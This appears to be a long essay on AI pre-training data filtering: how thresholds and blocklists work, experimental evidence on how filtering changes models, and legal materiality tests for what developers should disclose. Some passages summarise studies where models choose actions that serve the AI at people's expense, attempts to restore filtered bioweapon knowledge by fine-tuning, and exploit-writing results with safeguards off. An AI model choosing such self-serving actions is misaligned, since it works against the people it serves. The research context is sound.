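Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. For two of the classifiers, Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences with a toxicity score of 0.8 or more, in line with earlier research. If the score is an accurate probability, a sentence that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being toxic. Removing it carries a 20% risk of a false removal, and keeping it carries an 80% risk of a miss. These risks balance only if a false removal is four times as bad as a miss, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad, and a threshold of 0.2 implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false removal.

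Real scores are rarely such accurate probabilities, so the ratios are approximate. Even so, testing can only measure how many errors of each kind a threshold produces. The developer still has to decide how many pages on sexual health are worth losing to keep out one abusive page. A Chinese standard settles part of this question by allowing up to 5% of training data to be illegal or harmful, according to The Diplomat (2025).

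The right balance also depends on what the data is for. *Alignment Pretraining* used a filter designed to catch nearly all negative writing about AI, even if that meant many false removals. It flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data. This made sense for an experiment that needed a clean comparison, but the paper describes the filter as probably unsuitable for a production model.

Developers must also decide how much text to remove when a filter finds a match. C4's builders removed the whole page if it contained a listed word. Dodge and colleagues' counts for C4 with and without the word list show that this removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A long article is more likely than a short advert to contain a listed word, so the rule deletes a disproportionate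 amount of long writing.

Removing single sentences keeps more text but can distort what is left. A history of segregation might keep its account of the laws but lose the quotations that show how officials talked about Black people. Removing whole sites discards the most text. OSCAR's builders used a blocklist that includes several social networks because some users post adult material there, and blocking a network also removes everything its other users wrote. A developer can also rewrite offending sentences. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found, in a test on small models, that rewriting reduced bias less than deletion did.

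Exceptions for news, medicine or history can prevent many bad removals. C4's word list had none, which is one reason it deleted so many medical and legal pages. But a developer still has to decide what each exception covers. A medical exception, for example, might or might not include a forum where people exchange advice on taking hormones without a prescription. Some doctors would call the forum dangerous, and others would say its users need accurate information more than most patients do.

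Filtering news also requires value choices. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data, where it can influence how models answer questions about China. Exempting all news from the filter, or not filtering at all, lets this material in, so neither option is neutral. A developer that excludes state media must decide which publicly funded broadcasters are independent enough to keep.

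### Filters meant to reduce bias

A filter that aims to make data more balanced might seem neutral, and DeepSeek presents its work on statistical biases this way. In a 2025 document, DeepSeek treats this work as a separate step from removing harmful content and describes the result as "enhancing fairness".

A dataset is biased only relative to some standard, and DeepSeek doesn't give one. Suppose a corpus contains ten pages that call Taiwan a country for every page that calls it a province of China. A developer could keep that ratio because it reflects what people have written, give both views equal space, or adjust the ratio to match public opinion in Taiwan, public opinion in China or the official position of a government. The developer could describe any of these choices as reducing bias, but would be taking a position on Taiwan in every case.

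The same problem arises with moral values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty, including DeepSeek-V3, answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, so this bias remained, whatever other biases DeepSeek reduced. The study didn't test filtering, and the American slant may come partly from post-training. A Chinese developer could reasonably see the slant as a bias to correct, while an American developer might not notice it. Either developer would be making a value choice, whether it changed the slant or left it alone.

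DeepSeek published its explanation while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values", and Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of sensitive keywords. This gives readers a reason to ask what DeepSeek means by bias, but it doesn't show that the company's bias step removes political content. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that Chinese models refuse to answer political questions much more often than other models. But *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such limits could come from the training data, fine-tuning or filters added later.

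Ball and Hackemann argue that the same filtering methods can serve safety or censorship, depending on who defines the values. They accept that societies disagree about where hate speech begins, and they reserve "misuse" for clearer cases, such as filtering that violates internationally recognised human rights. Most value choices in filtering fall far short of misuse in this sense. A developer deciding whether to remove pornography, for example, is choosing between positions that reasonable people hold.

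### Categories that nobody disputes

Not every filter involves a contested choice. Informed people don't reasonably disagree about whether to remove images of child sexual abuse, and when a developer deletes images that match a catalogue of confirmed files, almost nothing is left to dispute. Stanford CRFM's model answer for describing data processing simply lists the removal of such images alongside deduplication and language identification, which seems sufficient for this kind of filter. Removing credit card numbers, which DeepSeek says it does, is a similar case.

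Harder cases begin when the filter goes beyond the catalogue. To find new images of abuse, a developer needs a classifier, which may also flag a medical photograph of a child's rash, a family picture from the beach or an adult who looks young. Most people would accept many false removals of this kind to avoid a single miss, so a low threshold is easy to defend. But the same reasoning could lead a developer to remove every photograph of a child. A company that makes software for children's doctors could reasonably object, since the model might then be much less useful to it. Drawings and computer-generated images raise another question because countries differ on when they are illegal.

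Text is harder still, because a survivor's memoir, a court judgment, a novel about abuse and a guide that teaches parents to recognise grooming may all describe the sexual abuse of children. A word list strict enough to catch text written for abusers would probably remove all four. People who agree completely about the images could disagree about the novel, and a charity building a helpline chatbot for survivors would have good reason to want the memoir and the guide kept.

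## How filtering changes the finished model

Researchers test whether filtering changes a model by training two models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing them. Because training is expensive, most of these experiments use models much smaller than commercial ones. A single training run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end AI chips. The largest model of known size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. The filtered models do behave differently from the unfiltered ones, but not always in the way a customer would guess from the filter's name.

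### Dangerous knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's classifier-based filter for weapons information in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for both models in each pair. Anthropic calls the models "medium" and hasn't published their exact size. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science, where guessing would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code didn't fall significantly. The effect is probably real, since the margin of error on each score was only 0.4 points, but even the unfiltered model did only a little better than guessing.

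Chen and colleagues also added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had sorted test documents better than their other classifiers. With this check, the filter no longer lowered the model's score on the weapons questions but raised it slightly. They think the likely reason is that the test documents were written by AI models and differed from real training data. A developer that reported only its classifier's accuracy on such a test could therefore mislead customers about how well its filter worked.

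O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a much larger effect with a cruder filter. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two words from a list related to biological threats, such as "pathogen". This removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. They then tested the models on biology that could serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original multiple-choice test right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

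O'Brien and colleagues tested whether users of an open model could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pre-training. They point out that 10,000 steps isn't a lot in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text than running more steps, since the dataset they used and its companion tests cost over $200,000 to make.

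Later research has questioned how much of this resistance comes from the missing information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that how quickly a model relearns a subject also depends on how its parameters are scaled, which can change without affecting its answers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral data from models that work with proteins instead of text made them worse at predictions about viral proteins, but training them on the withheld data closed the gap. Filtering still compares well with the alternatives, and *DETER* (2026) uses it as the main baseline for a new method of making models hard to retrain.

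A filtered model can also use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such a passage itself, although its user could often do the same without the model. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful text stopped the models from using the supplied passage, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

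### Useful knowledge

The same techniques can remove knowledge that customers need. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters without medical text, removing whole documents in some runs and only the medical words and phrases in others. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small perform too poorly on those subjects to show an effect.

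With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. With single tokens filtered instead, it only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th. The effect was greater in larger models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their results outside medicine and biology stayed about the same.

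The token-filtered models often answered patients' questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the answers, rated theirs at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. The filtered models still produced medical words but almost always used them wrongly.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove as much medical text as they could. A pornography filter that catches some clinic pages by mistake would do far less damage, though no experiment here measures that damage. But the company building the sexual-health chatbot can't assume that its model will answer "I don't know" when asked about a subject that a filter removed.

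The unit of removal, whether whole documents or single tokens, also affected how well the model learned from later training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary ones. A disclosure that mentions only that medical content was filtered would not distinguish between these two models.

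### Toxic text

Models trained on less toxic text produce less of it but are also worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* showed this in 2023 with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. The team removed documents from C4 at five thresholds for Perspective's toxicity score, then fine-tuned each model on the task it would be tested on. Even after fine-tuning, the models trained on the most heavily filtered data were the worst at identifying toxic text. The best results on this task came from a filter that removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores, so a firm building a content-moderation tool would want a model trained on more toxic text.

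The choice of threshold also affected ordinary question answering. At 0.95, the filter removed 2% of the data and the average score rose by 0.2%. At 0.3, it removed 39% and the average fell by 2.7%. The team notes that part of the drop may come from training on less data.

Quality filtering had nearly the opposite effect, improving question answering but making the models more likely to produce toxic text. A developer that reports filtering "for quality and safety" therefore combines two steps that pushed toxicity in opposite directions in this experiment. Customers would need to know how strong each filter was to predict the result.

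Most people use models after post-training, which can change the effects of filtering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. In other runs, they added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, up to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that any harm couldn't come from losing clean text. They trained each version twice.

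The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
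| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on human preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model whose training data included 4chan text was initially more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every treatment meant to reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxic behaviour easier to suppress. With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data.

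These results show that reducing the amount of toxic training data doesn't guarantee a less toxic model. They don't show that developers should stop filtering abuse, because some of the differences are small, and strong steering damaged the general language ability of the model trained on 4chan more than that of the other model. Li and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective, so their results depend on how Perspective scores it.

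Removing text about biological threats worked well, but removing toxic text had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not on tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Rathi and Radford make a related point about refusals. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, whereas abuse mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested its own directly.

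### A community's language

C4's word list removed a lot of African American English, so a model trained on data filtered with it might well be worse at understanding the dialect. None of the experiments described here tested this.

The closest evidence is about removing subjects rather than dialects. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that leaving out PubMed, a collection of medical research, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8% but the average across all subjects by only 1.2%. A loss that matters a great deal to one group of users can therefore barely change the overall score. But leaving out a collection of academic papers didn't lower scores on academic questions, perhaps because web pages and books covered the same material. How much a model loses depends partly on whether the missing language or subject appears elsewhere in its data.

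A company could try to close the gap by fine-tuning the model on the missing dialect. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research that found that, for languages with little available text, learning from related languages helps more during pre-training than later. If the same is true of dialects, fine-tuning might not close the gap completely.

### Text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, filtering out most text about AI made models choose better behaviour in a multiple-choice test. The researchers asked 6.9-billion-parameter models what they would do in thousands of situations, such as designing their own successor. Each question offered one acceptable action and one that served the AI at people's expense. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

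Adding text worked better than removing it. The team left the original data unfiltered and added AI-written documents showing AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total. The model chose the bad action only 9% of the time on the main questions. A customer who knew only about a developer's filter would have missed the more important decision to add such documents.

These percentages describe choices on a two-option test, not behaviour in use. A model that answered at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't imply a settled preference for misbehaving. The team trained each model only once because of the cost, and acknowledges that its models are too weak for more realistic tests.

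### What later training changes

Post-training reduced the effect of the AI filter but didn't remove it. After the filtered and unfiltered models went through the same post-training, the gap between them on the main questions shrank from 14 percentage points to between 4 and 10, depending on the opening instruction. With the instruction "You are an AI assistant", for example, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 41% of the time and the filtered one 31%.

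The same experiment produced a result like Li and colleagues'. A model pre-trained on extra documents about AI behaving badly behaved worse than the unfiltered model before post-training but better afterwards. The extra documents may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. OLMo 3, a finished open model of similar size, chose the bad action about 15% of the time, less often than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. Other parts of training can evidently matter more than this filter did.

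Post-training also leaves other signs of the original data in place. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 2 that were and weren't trained on certain documents. About nine-tenths of the measured difference between them remained after full post-training. The measure shows only whether a model was trained on a document, not whether the document still affects the model's answers.

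Filtering post-training data also affects the finished model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested several ways of filtering a chat dataset before fine-tuning four models on it. Fine-tuning added the least misalignment when the filter used predictions of which examples would cause problems, though an ordinary classifier did equally well on one model.

Data that has passed a safety filter can still give a model unwanted traits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found it in a different setting.

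### Abilities that developers didn't train for

A model can become good at something without training aimed at it. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. The system card also reports how well the model can find and exploit software flaws with its safeguards switched off. The table compares Opus 5 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, which is stronger at these tasks.

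| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in Firefox, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Open-source targets on which the model had some success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47% |

Anthropic attributes these skills to general improvements in the model. That is plausible, since someone very good at writing and debugging code already has much of what they need to find weaknesses in it.

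The example shows why a statement about what a developer left out of training is poor evidence of what a model can't do. A hospital that read only Anthropic's sentence about training might conclude that Opus 5 was bad at hacking, but the test results show otherwise. The example can't show that filtering out writing about security would fail, because Anthropic described only which tasks it trained the model on and didn't claim to have filtered out such writing.

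Removal can also be incomplete. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents. Some of the documents contained a few words of French, and the model learned basic French from them. A filter that works on whole documents could miss dangerous information in the same way.

### How strong the evidence is

The best-supported finding is that removing a factual subject from pre-training data makes a model worse at that subject. Three teams found this with different filters, and the effect grew with model size in the one experiment that tested a wide range of sizes. There is also good evidence that filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it, because two teams found this with different data and methods.

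Several other results come from a single team and small models. The evidence that toxic data helps after post-training comes mainly from models with a billion parameters, and the evidence that filtering affects refusals comes mainly from models with 1.8 billion. The effect of text about AI appeared in somewhat larger models, but the team didn't test the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use in post-training. That training might erase the effect, or more of the effect might remain if larger models better retain what they learn in pre-training.

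Nobody has published measurements of how data filtering changed GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can test these models for gaps in medicine or in a dialect, but they can't tell whether a filter caused a gap without a second model trained on the unfiltered data. Only the developers have that data, and training a second model of that size would be extremely expensive even for them. They could more easily run the comparison on a small model, as Anthropic did with weapons information, and publish the result with the description of the filter.

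## Which facts about a filter are material

A developer could publish thousands of details about its filters, from every word on a blocklist to the settings for finding duplicates, but most customers would have no use for most of them. Securities and consumer law deal with a similar problem through materiality, the legal test of whether a fact would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Judges and lawmakers developed the test for subjects such as takeovers, cold remedies and advertisements, but much of their reasoning also applies to filters.

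### How courts and regulators decide what matters

The main American test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC's shares and placed five of the ten directors on TSC's board. The board then proposed selling everything TSC owned to National, and the shareholders agreed. One of them, Northway, sued because the document recommending the deal had left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

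A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important when voting. Northway had to prove that the fact would probably have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, but not that it would have changed anyone's vote.

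Shareholders could already read that National owned 34% of TSC and had chosen half its board, so the Court wouldn't rule, without a trial, that the chairman's identity was material. But it added that omitting the 34% stake and the five board members would have been materially misleading beyond dispute. How much a fact about a filter matters also depends on what else the customer knows. For example, a threshold of 0.8 means very little to someone who doesn't know what the classifier was meant to detect.

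In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to an uncertain event. Over two years, Basic discussed a merger with another company and publicly denied it three times. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected this rule because it would be convenient for managers but had nothing to do with what investors care about. Instead, it considered both how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company. It reasoned that being bought out is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so even early talks can be material, although many of them fail.

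The Court also held that a company's wish for secrecy has no bearing on whether a fact is material, though it may affect whether the company has a duty to disclose it. A developer that wants to hide its word list from people who would evade it therefore has an argument for withholding the list, but not for calling it immaterial. A false statement is not enough for a claim if the fact is trivial, such as the number of hashes a developer used to find duplicates, which almost no customer cares about.

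The third case concerned Zicam, a nasal cold remedy. According to *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (Brecher, 2012), a law journal article named after the case, Matrixx sold millions of Zicam products between 1999 and 2003 and received between 12 and 23 reports of users losing their sense of smell. Two of the experts who reported cases also pointed the company to earlier studies linking zinc in the nose to loss of smell. Matrixx publicly denied any connection, and investors sued. The trial court dismissed the case because the number of reports wasn't statistically significant. Under a similar rule, another court had excused a drug company that told investors about deaths linked to its product only after there had been ten.

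In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this rule. *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Test for Materiality*, a note by the law firm Cooley, quotes the Court's reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so reasonable investors sometimes would too. Reports of side effects are still not enough by themselves, and courts must look at their source, content and context. In this case, researchers had suggested a plausible biological cause, Zicam made up 70% of the company's sales, and customers worried about their sense of smell could easily switch to another cold remedy.

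Brecher agrees with the result but thinks the standard is so vague that companies won't know what to disclose and may disclose too much. The criticism is fair and applies even more to filters, because developers have no decided cases to guide them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. Under its policy statement on deception, a fact is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it (FTC, 1983). The FTC presumes that some facts are material, including those that significantly involve health or safety and those that the seller should have known an ordinary customer would need. In other cases it may ask for evidence, such as a survey or proof that customers pay more for the feature in question.

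The European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) prohibits a business from omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision if the omission is likely to lead to a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Transactional decisions include whether to buy a product, on what terms, and whether to keep it. This test is stricter than the one in *TSC*, which only requires that a fact be important to the person deciding.

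### Whom the tests protect

Most of these rules would not help a company that licenses a model. *TSC* protects shareholders who are voting, and *Basic* and *Matrixx* protect people who buy or sell shares. A developer's investors might be able to rely on these cases if a badly designed filter threatened its main product, but its customers could not. The EU directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. It could cover a patient who pays to use the sexual-health chatbot, but not the company that built the chatbot on someone else's model.

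A second EU law, *Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), partly fills this gap. The European Commission explains that the directive's rules on misleading advertising now apply only between businesses. They cover advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to affect their economic behaviour. A claim about safety filtering would probably count as advertising on a sales page, but it might not in a public summary, because the developer publishes the summary to comply with the law.

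The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already acted on a claim about training data. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision had claimed to train its facial recognition software on millions of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of them. The FTC finalised a settlement the following month. The software went into home security products sold by another company, so the supplier of a component can be held to its claims as well as the seller of the finished product. But the case involved a specific number, which is much easier to disprove than a claim like "filtered for safety". A business also can't sue under the FTC Act and has to wait for the agency to act.

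The ordinary law of misrepresentation is probably more useful to an American licensee. Its conventional test of materiality, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *TSC*, is whether a reasonable person would attach importance to the fact in deciding what to do. The test isn't limited to investors or consumers. But a company that sues for fraud normally has to show that it relied on the statement, which is difficult if nobody there read the model's documentation.

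The tests are a sensible way to decide what belongs in a filtering disclosure, even where no court would enforce them. They suggest that a fact about a filter is material to a user if the filter changes how the model behaves in the user's field, the user can't easily discover the change, and knowing about it would change a decision. Each of these conditions is open to objections.

### Filters and later training

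Removing a factual subject from pre-training data makes a model worse at that subject, but post-training probably affects a model's tone and manners more than any filter does. Some experiments found that models trained on abusive text were easier to correct afterwards. A customer who cares only about politeness can therefore reasonably ignore most facts about toxicity filters.

Post-training normally uses much less text than pre-training, so a developer that has removed most writing about sexually transmitted infections can't count on post-training to restore the knowledge the model would have gained from it. Even if post-training has a larger effect than the filter, facts about both are material.

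*Matrixx* gives some guidance on how much evidence a customer needs. Without published measurements for the leading commercial models, a rule that demanded proof would make almost every fact about their filters immaterial. But the mere existence of a filter is weak evidence of a gap, just as a few reports of lost smell would have been weak evidence without the research on zinc. If the developer checked a sample of the pages removed as pornography and found that a tenth gave medical advice, a sexual-health charity would have good reason to act, even without proof that the finished model was worse.

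### Users who can test the model

Developers could also argue that customers don't need to know about the filter because they can try the model. The charity wants correct answers, and it can check for those more directly with test questions than with any description of the training data. The FTC's policy gives this argument some support. The FTC looks closely before bringing a case when a product is inexpensive, easy for consumers to evaluate and bought often, because a seller who misleads consumers will lose repeat business. A model that costs a fraction of a cent per answer might seem to meet these conditions.

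But gaps in a model are often hard to find. Suppose that 2% of the questions people ask a chatbot concern a topic that the filter removed, and that the model gets a quarter of these wrong, so that the filter causes a failure on one question in 200. A company that tests the model with randomly chosen questions needs about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure, which is 50 hours of work if an expert takes five minutes to check each answer. A company that knows which topic the filter removed can ask about that topic directly, and needs only 11 questions for the same chance. Because disclosure makes testing much less work, the fact that companies can test a model is partly a reason to disclose what was filtered.

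Testing also doesn't show why an answer is wrong, and the remedy depends on the cause. The company may need to supply the missing text if a filter removed the subject, but extra text may not help if post-training taught the model to avoid it. Nor can a school try every prompt that might bring out something the filter should have caught. And customers have to repeat their tests for every model they consider and every new version.

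The objection succeeds where the filter's effect is obvious. Anyone who speaks Spanish can find out in a few minutes whether a model writes it well, so a customer gains little from knowing the language filter's cut-off score. In the terms of *TSC*, information that customers can easily get is already part of the total mix. A fact can therefore be less important to a bank with its own testing team than to a charity with two employees.

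### Whether anyone would decide differently

Most companies probably choose a model for its price, speed and general ability. A disclosure about filtering would rarely change their choice, but it could change how they use the model. A company that learns that its model was trained on very little writing about gonorrhoea could add a search tool, fine-tune the model, have a nurse check its answers or keep its chatbot off the subject.

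The FTC's test can cover these decisions because it includes conduct regarding a product as well as the choice of one. The EU's definition of a transactional decision is narrower. It would include dropping the model or paying less for it, but whether it would include fine-tuning is unclear.

Whether a fact is material also depends on the available alternatives. Zicam's customers could buy another cold remedy, but if every model on the market had gone through a similar filter, knowing this wouldn't help a company choose between them. It would still help the company decide what to add.

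The kinds of evidence that the FTC accepts would help to establish how often licensees would act on such information. For instance, a developer could survey its customers or see whether they would pay more for a model with a documented exception for medical writing.

### Users with different needs

A filter that removes all frank writing about sex may suit a primary school but be a serious defect for a sexual-health charity. This makes it hard to say what a single "reasonable user" would want to know. Shareholders also have different aims, but in *TSC* they were all voting on the same proposal. Users of a general-purpose model make far more varied decisions, so the comparison with securities law is weakest here.

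Consumer law solves part of the problem by taking into account the audience a seller targets. The FTC would judge a drug advertisement written for doctors by what doctors know, and the European Union uses the average member of the targeted group as its standard. So a developer that markets its model to hospitals should consider what a reasonable hospital needs to know.

This doesn't settle what to tell users of a model marketed to everyone, and no developer can write a separate disclosure for every trade. But different users often need the same fact for different reasons. If a developer said whether its definition of "sexual content" included health advice, both the school and the charity would learn what they needed.

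### Three readers of the same sentence

Suppose three organisations are considering a model whose documentation describes its training data only as "filtered for quality and safety". A sexual-health helpline wants a chatbot to answer questions about contraception and infections, a bank wants to summarise loan applications, and a history archive wants to catalogue letters from a civil war.

All the numbers in the table are invented. The first row is each organisation's estimate of the chance that the filter has seriously weakened the model for its work. Multiplying this by the cost of finding out too late gives the expected loss. The next rows depend on whether the filter made exceptions for serious writing about sex, money or violence. The developer knows whether it did, but the three organisations can only guess, and they put the chance that it made none at one in four. The last row is the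 price of a remedy, such as expert checking, that would prevent the loss completely.

| | Helpline | Bank | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the filter has weakened the model | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Cost if it has | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss | $80,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Yearly budget | $2 million | $5 billion | $300,000 |
| Expected loss as a share of budget | 4% | 0.0002% | 4% |
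| Chance and expected loss if there were no exceptions | 50%, $200,000 | 2.5%, $25,000 | 60%, $24,000 |
| Chance and expected loss if there were exceptions | 10%, $40,000 | 0.5%, $5,000 | 20%, $8,000 |
| Cost of a remedy | $100,000 | $100,000 | $15,000 |

The helpline has the largest expected loss, although the bank would lose the most from a problem and the archive is the most likely to have one. The bank and the archive have similar expected losses, but the archive's is 4% of its budget and the bank's is negligible. Expected loss relative to budget is the better guide to materiality, because in *Basic* the U.S. Supreme Court approved weighing an event in light of the company's activity as a whole.

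Given only the vague sentence, none of the three would pay for the remedy, because it costs more than the expected loss. If the developer disclosed that its filter had no exceptions, the helpline would spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200,000, and the archive would spend $15,000 to avoid one of $24,000, but the bank would still do nothing. The fact is therefore material to the helpline and the archive but not to the bank. Before the helpline learns whether the filter has exceptions, the disclosure is worth $25,000 to it, because there is a one in four chance that the disclosure will save it $100,000. The same calculation gives $2,250 for the archive and nothing for the bank.

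The result depends on the numbers used. If the remedy cost $250,000, the helpline would never buy it, so the disclosure would be worthless to the helpline on this calculation. In *Basic*, the Court also endorsed an expert committee's warning that materiality can't be reduced to a numerical formula. The calculation is useful for comparing users and facts, but it can't supply a cut-off for materiality.

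It also leaves out people who aren't making the decision. Someone who becomes pregnant after bad advice from the chatbot suffers a harm that may never appear in the helpline's accounts. This is a good reason to presume, as the FTC does, that facts significantly involving health are material.

In *TSC*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that doubts about a fact's importance should be resolved in favour of the people the rule protects, partly because management controls what the document contains. This reasoning favours disclosure when a developer isn't sure whether a fact matters, because the developer has similar control and can examine what its filter removed, which its customers can't do.

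### A ranking of filter facts

The ranking below is a default, like the FTC's presumptions, and a particular user's circumstances can overturn it. It puts first the facts that are likely to affect many users' decisions and hard for them to discover themselves.

| How often material | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | A weakness in the model that the developer has found and traced to the filter | It directly affects what the model can safely do |
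| Nearly always | The removal category and its exceptions | Users can see whether their field is affected and test for gaps |
| Usually | The rate of false removals in sensitive subjects or particular dialects | It indicates how large a gap may be |
| Usually | The stage of training at which the filter was used | It helps users choose a remedy |
| Usually | A major change to the filter between versions | Users may need to repeat their tests |
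| Sometimes | The method, and whether it removes pages or single sentences | A crude method suggests more false removals |
| Sometimes | Who labelled the classifier's training examples | It matters most when the category is contested |
| Rarely | The threshold without any error rates | The same score means different things on different classifiers |
| Rarely | The share of all data removed for any reason | Most of it may be spam and duplicates |
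| Rarely | Settings for deduplication and language identification | Most users can't connect them to any decision |

The threshold is low on the list, even though it is one of the most precise facts a developer could publish, because thresholds on different classifiers aren't directly comparable. A threshold of 0.8 on one classifier may remove more harmless writing than a threshold of 0.5 on another. Customers need to know how many errors of each kind the filter makes at the chosen threshold. Once they know that, the threshold adds little.

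The total share of data removed is also a poor guide to safety filtering, as the RefinedWeb figures showed. The share removed by the safety filter alone would be more useful, especially with a breakdown by subject.

Whether a developer checks for illegal images matters more than how it checks. A school would want to know that the developer compared every image with a catalogue of known abuse material, but would have no use for the name of the matching software.

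Even the lowest-ranked facts are occasionally material. For instance, tenancy agreements often share long passages of standard wording, so aggressive deduplication could remove most of the agreements from the training data. A company building a tool to check tenancy agreements would have good reason to ask how aggressive the deduplication was, even though almost every other customer could ignore that setting.

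## When a vague filtering statement misleads

A developer can leave out a material fact about its filter without misleading anyone. If its documentation never mentions filtering, customers have no reason to form a false belief about it. Suppose a developer removed pornography with a word list that also removed most clinics' pages about sexual health. The developer could say nothing, or write only that it prepares its data with care. It could also tell a half-truth, which is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. "We removed pornography but kept a large archive of medical research" would probably reassure a company building a sexual-health chatbot. Or the developer could write that the filter didn't affect medical pages, which would be false.

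### Silence and half-truths

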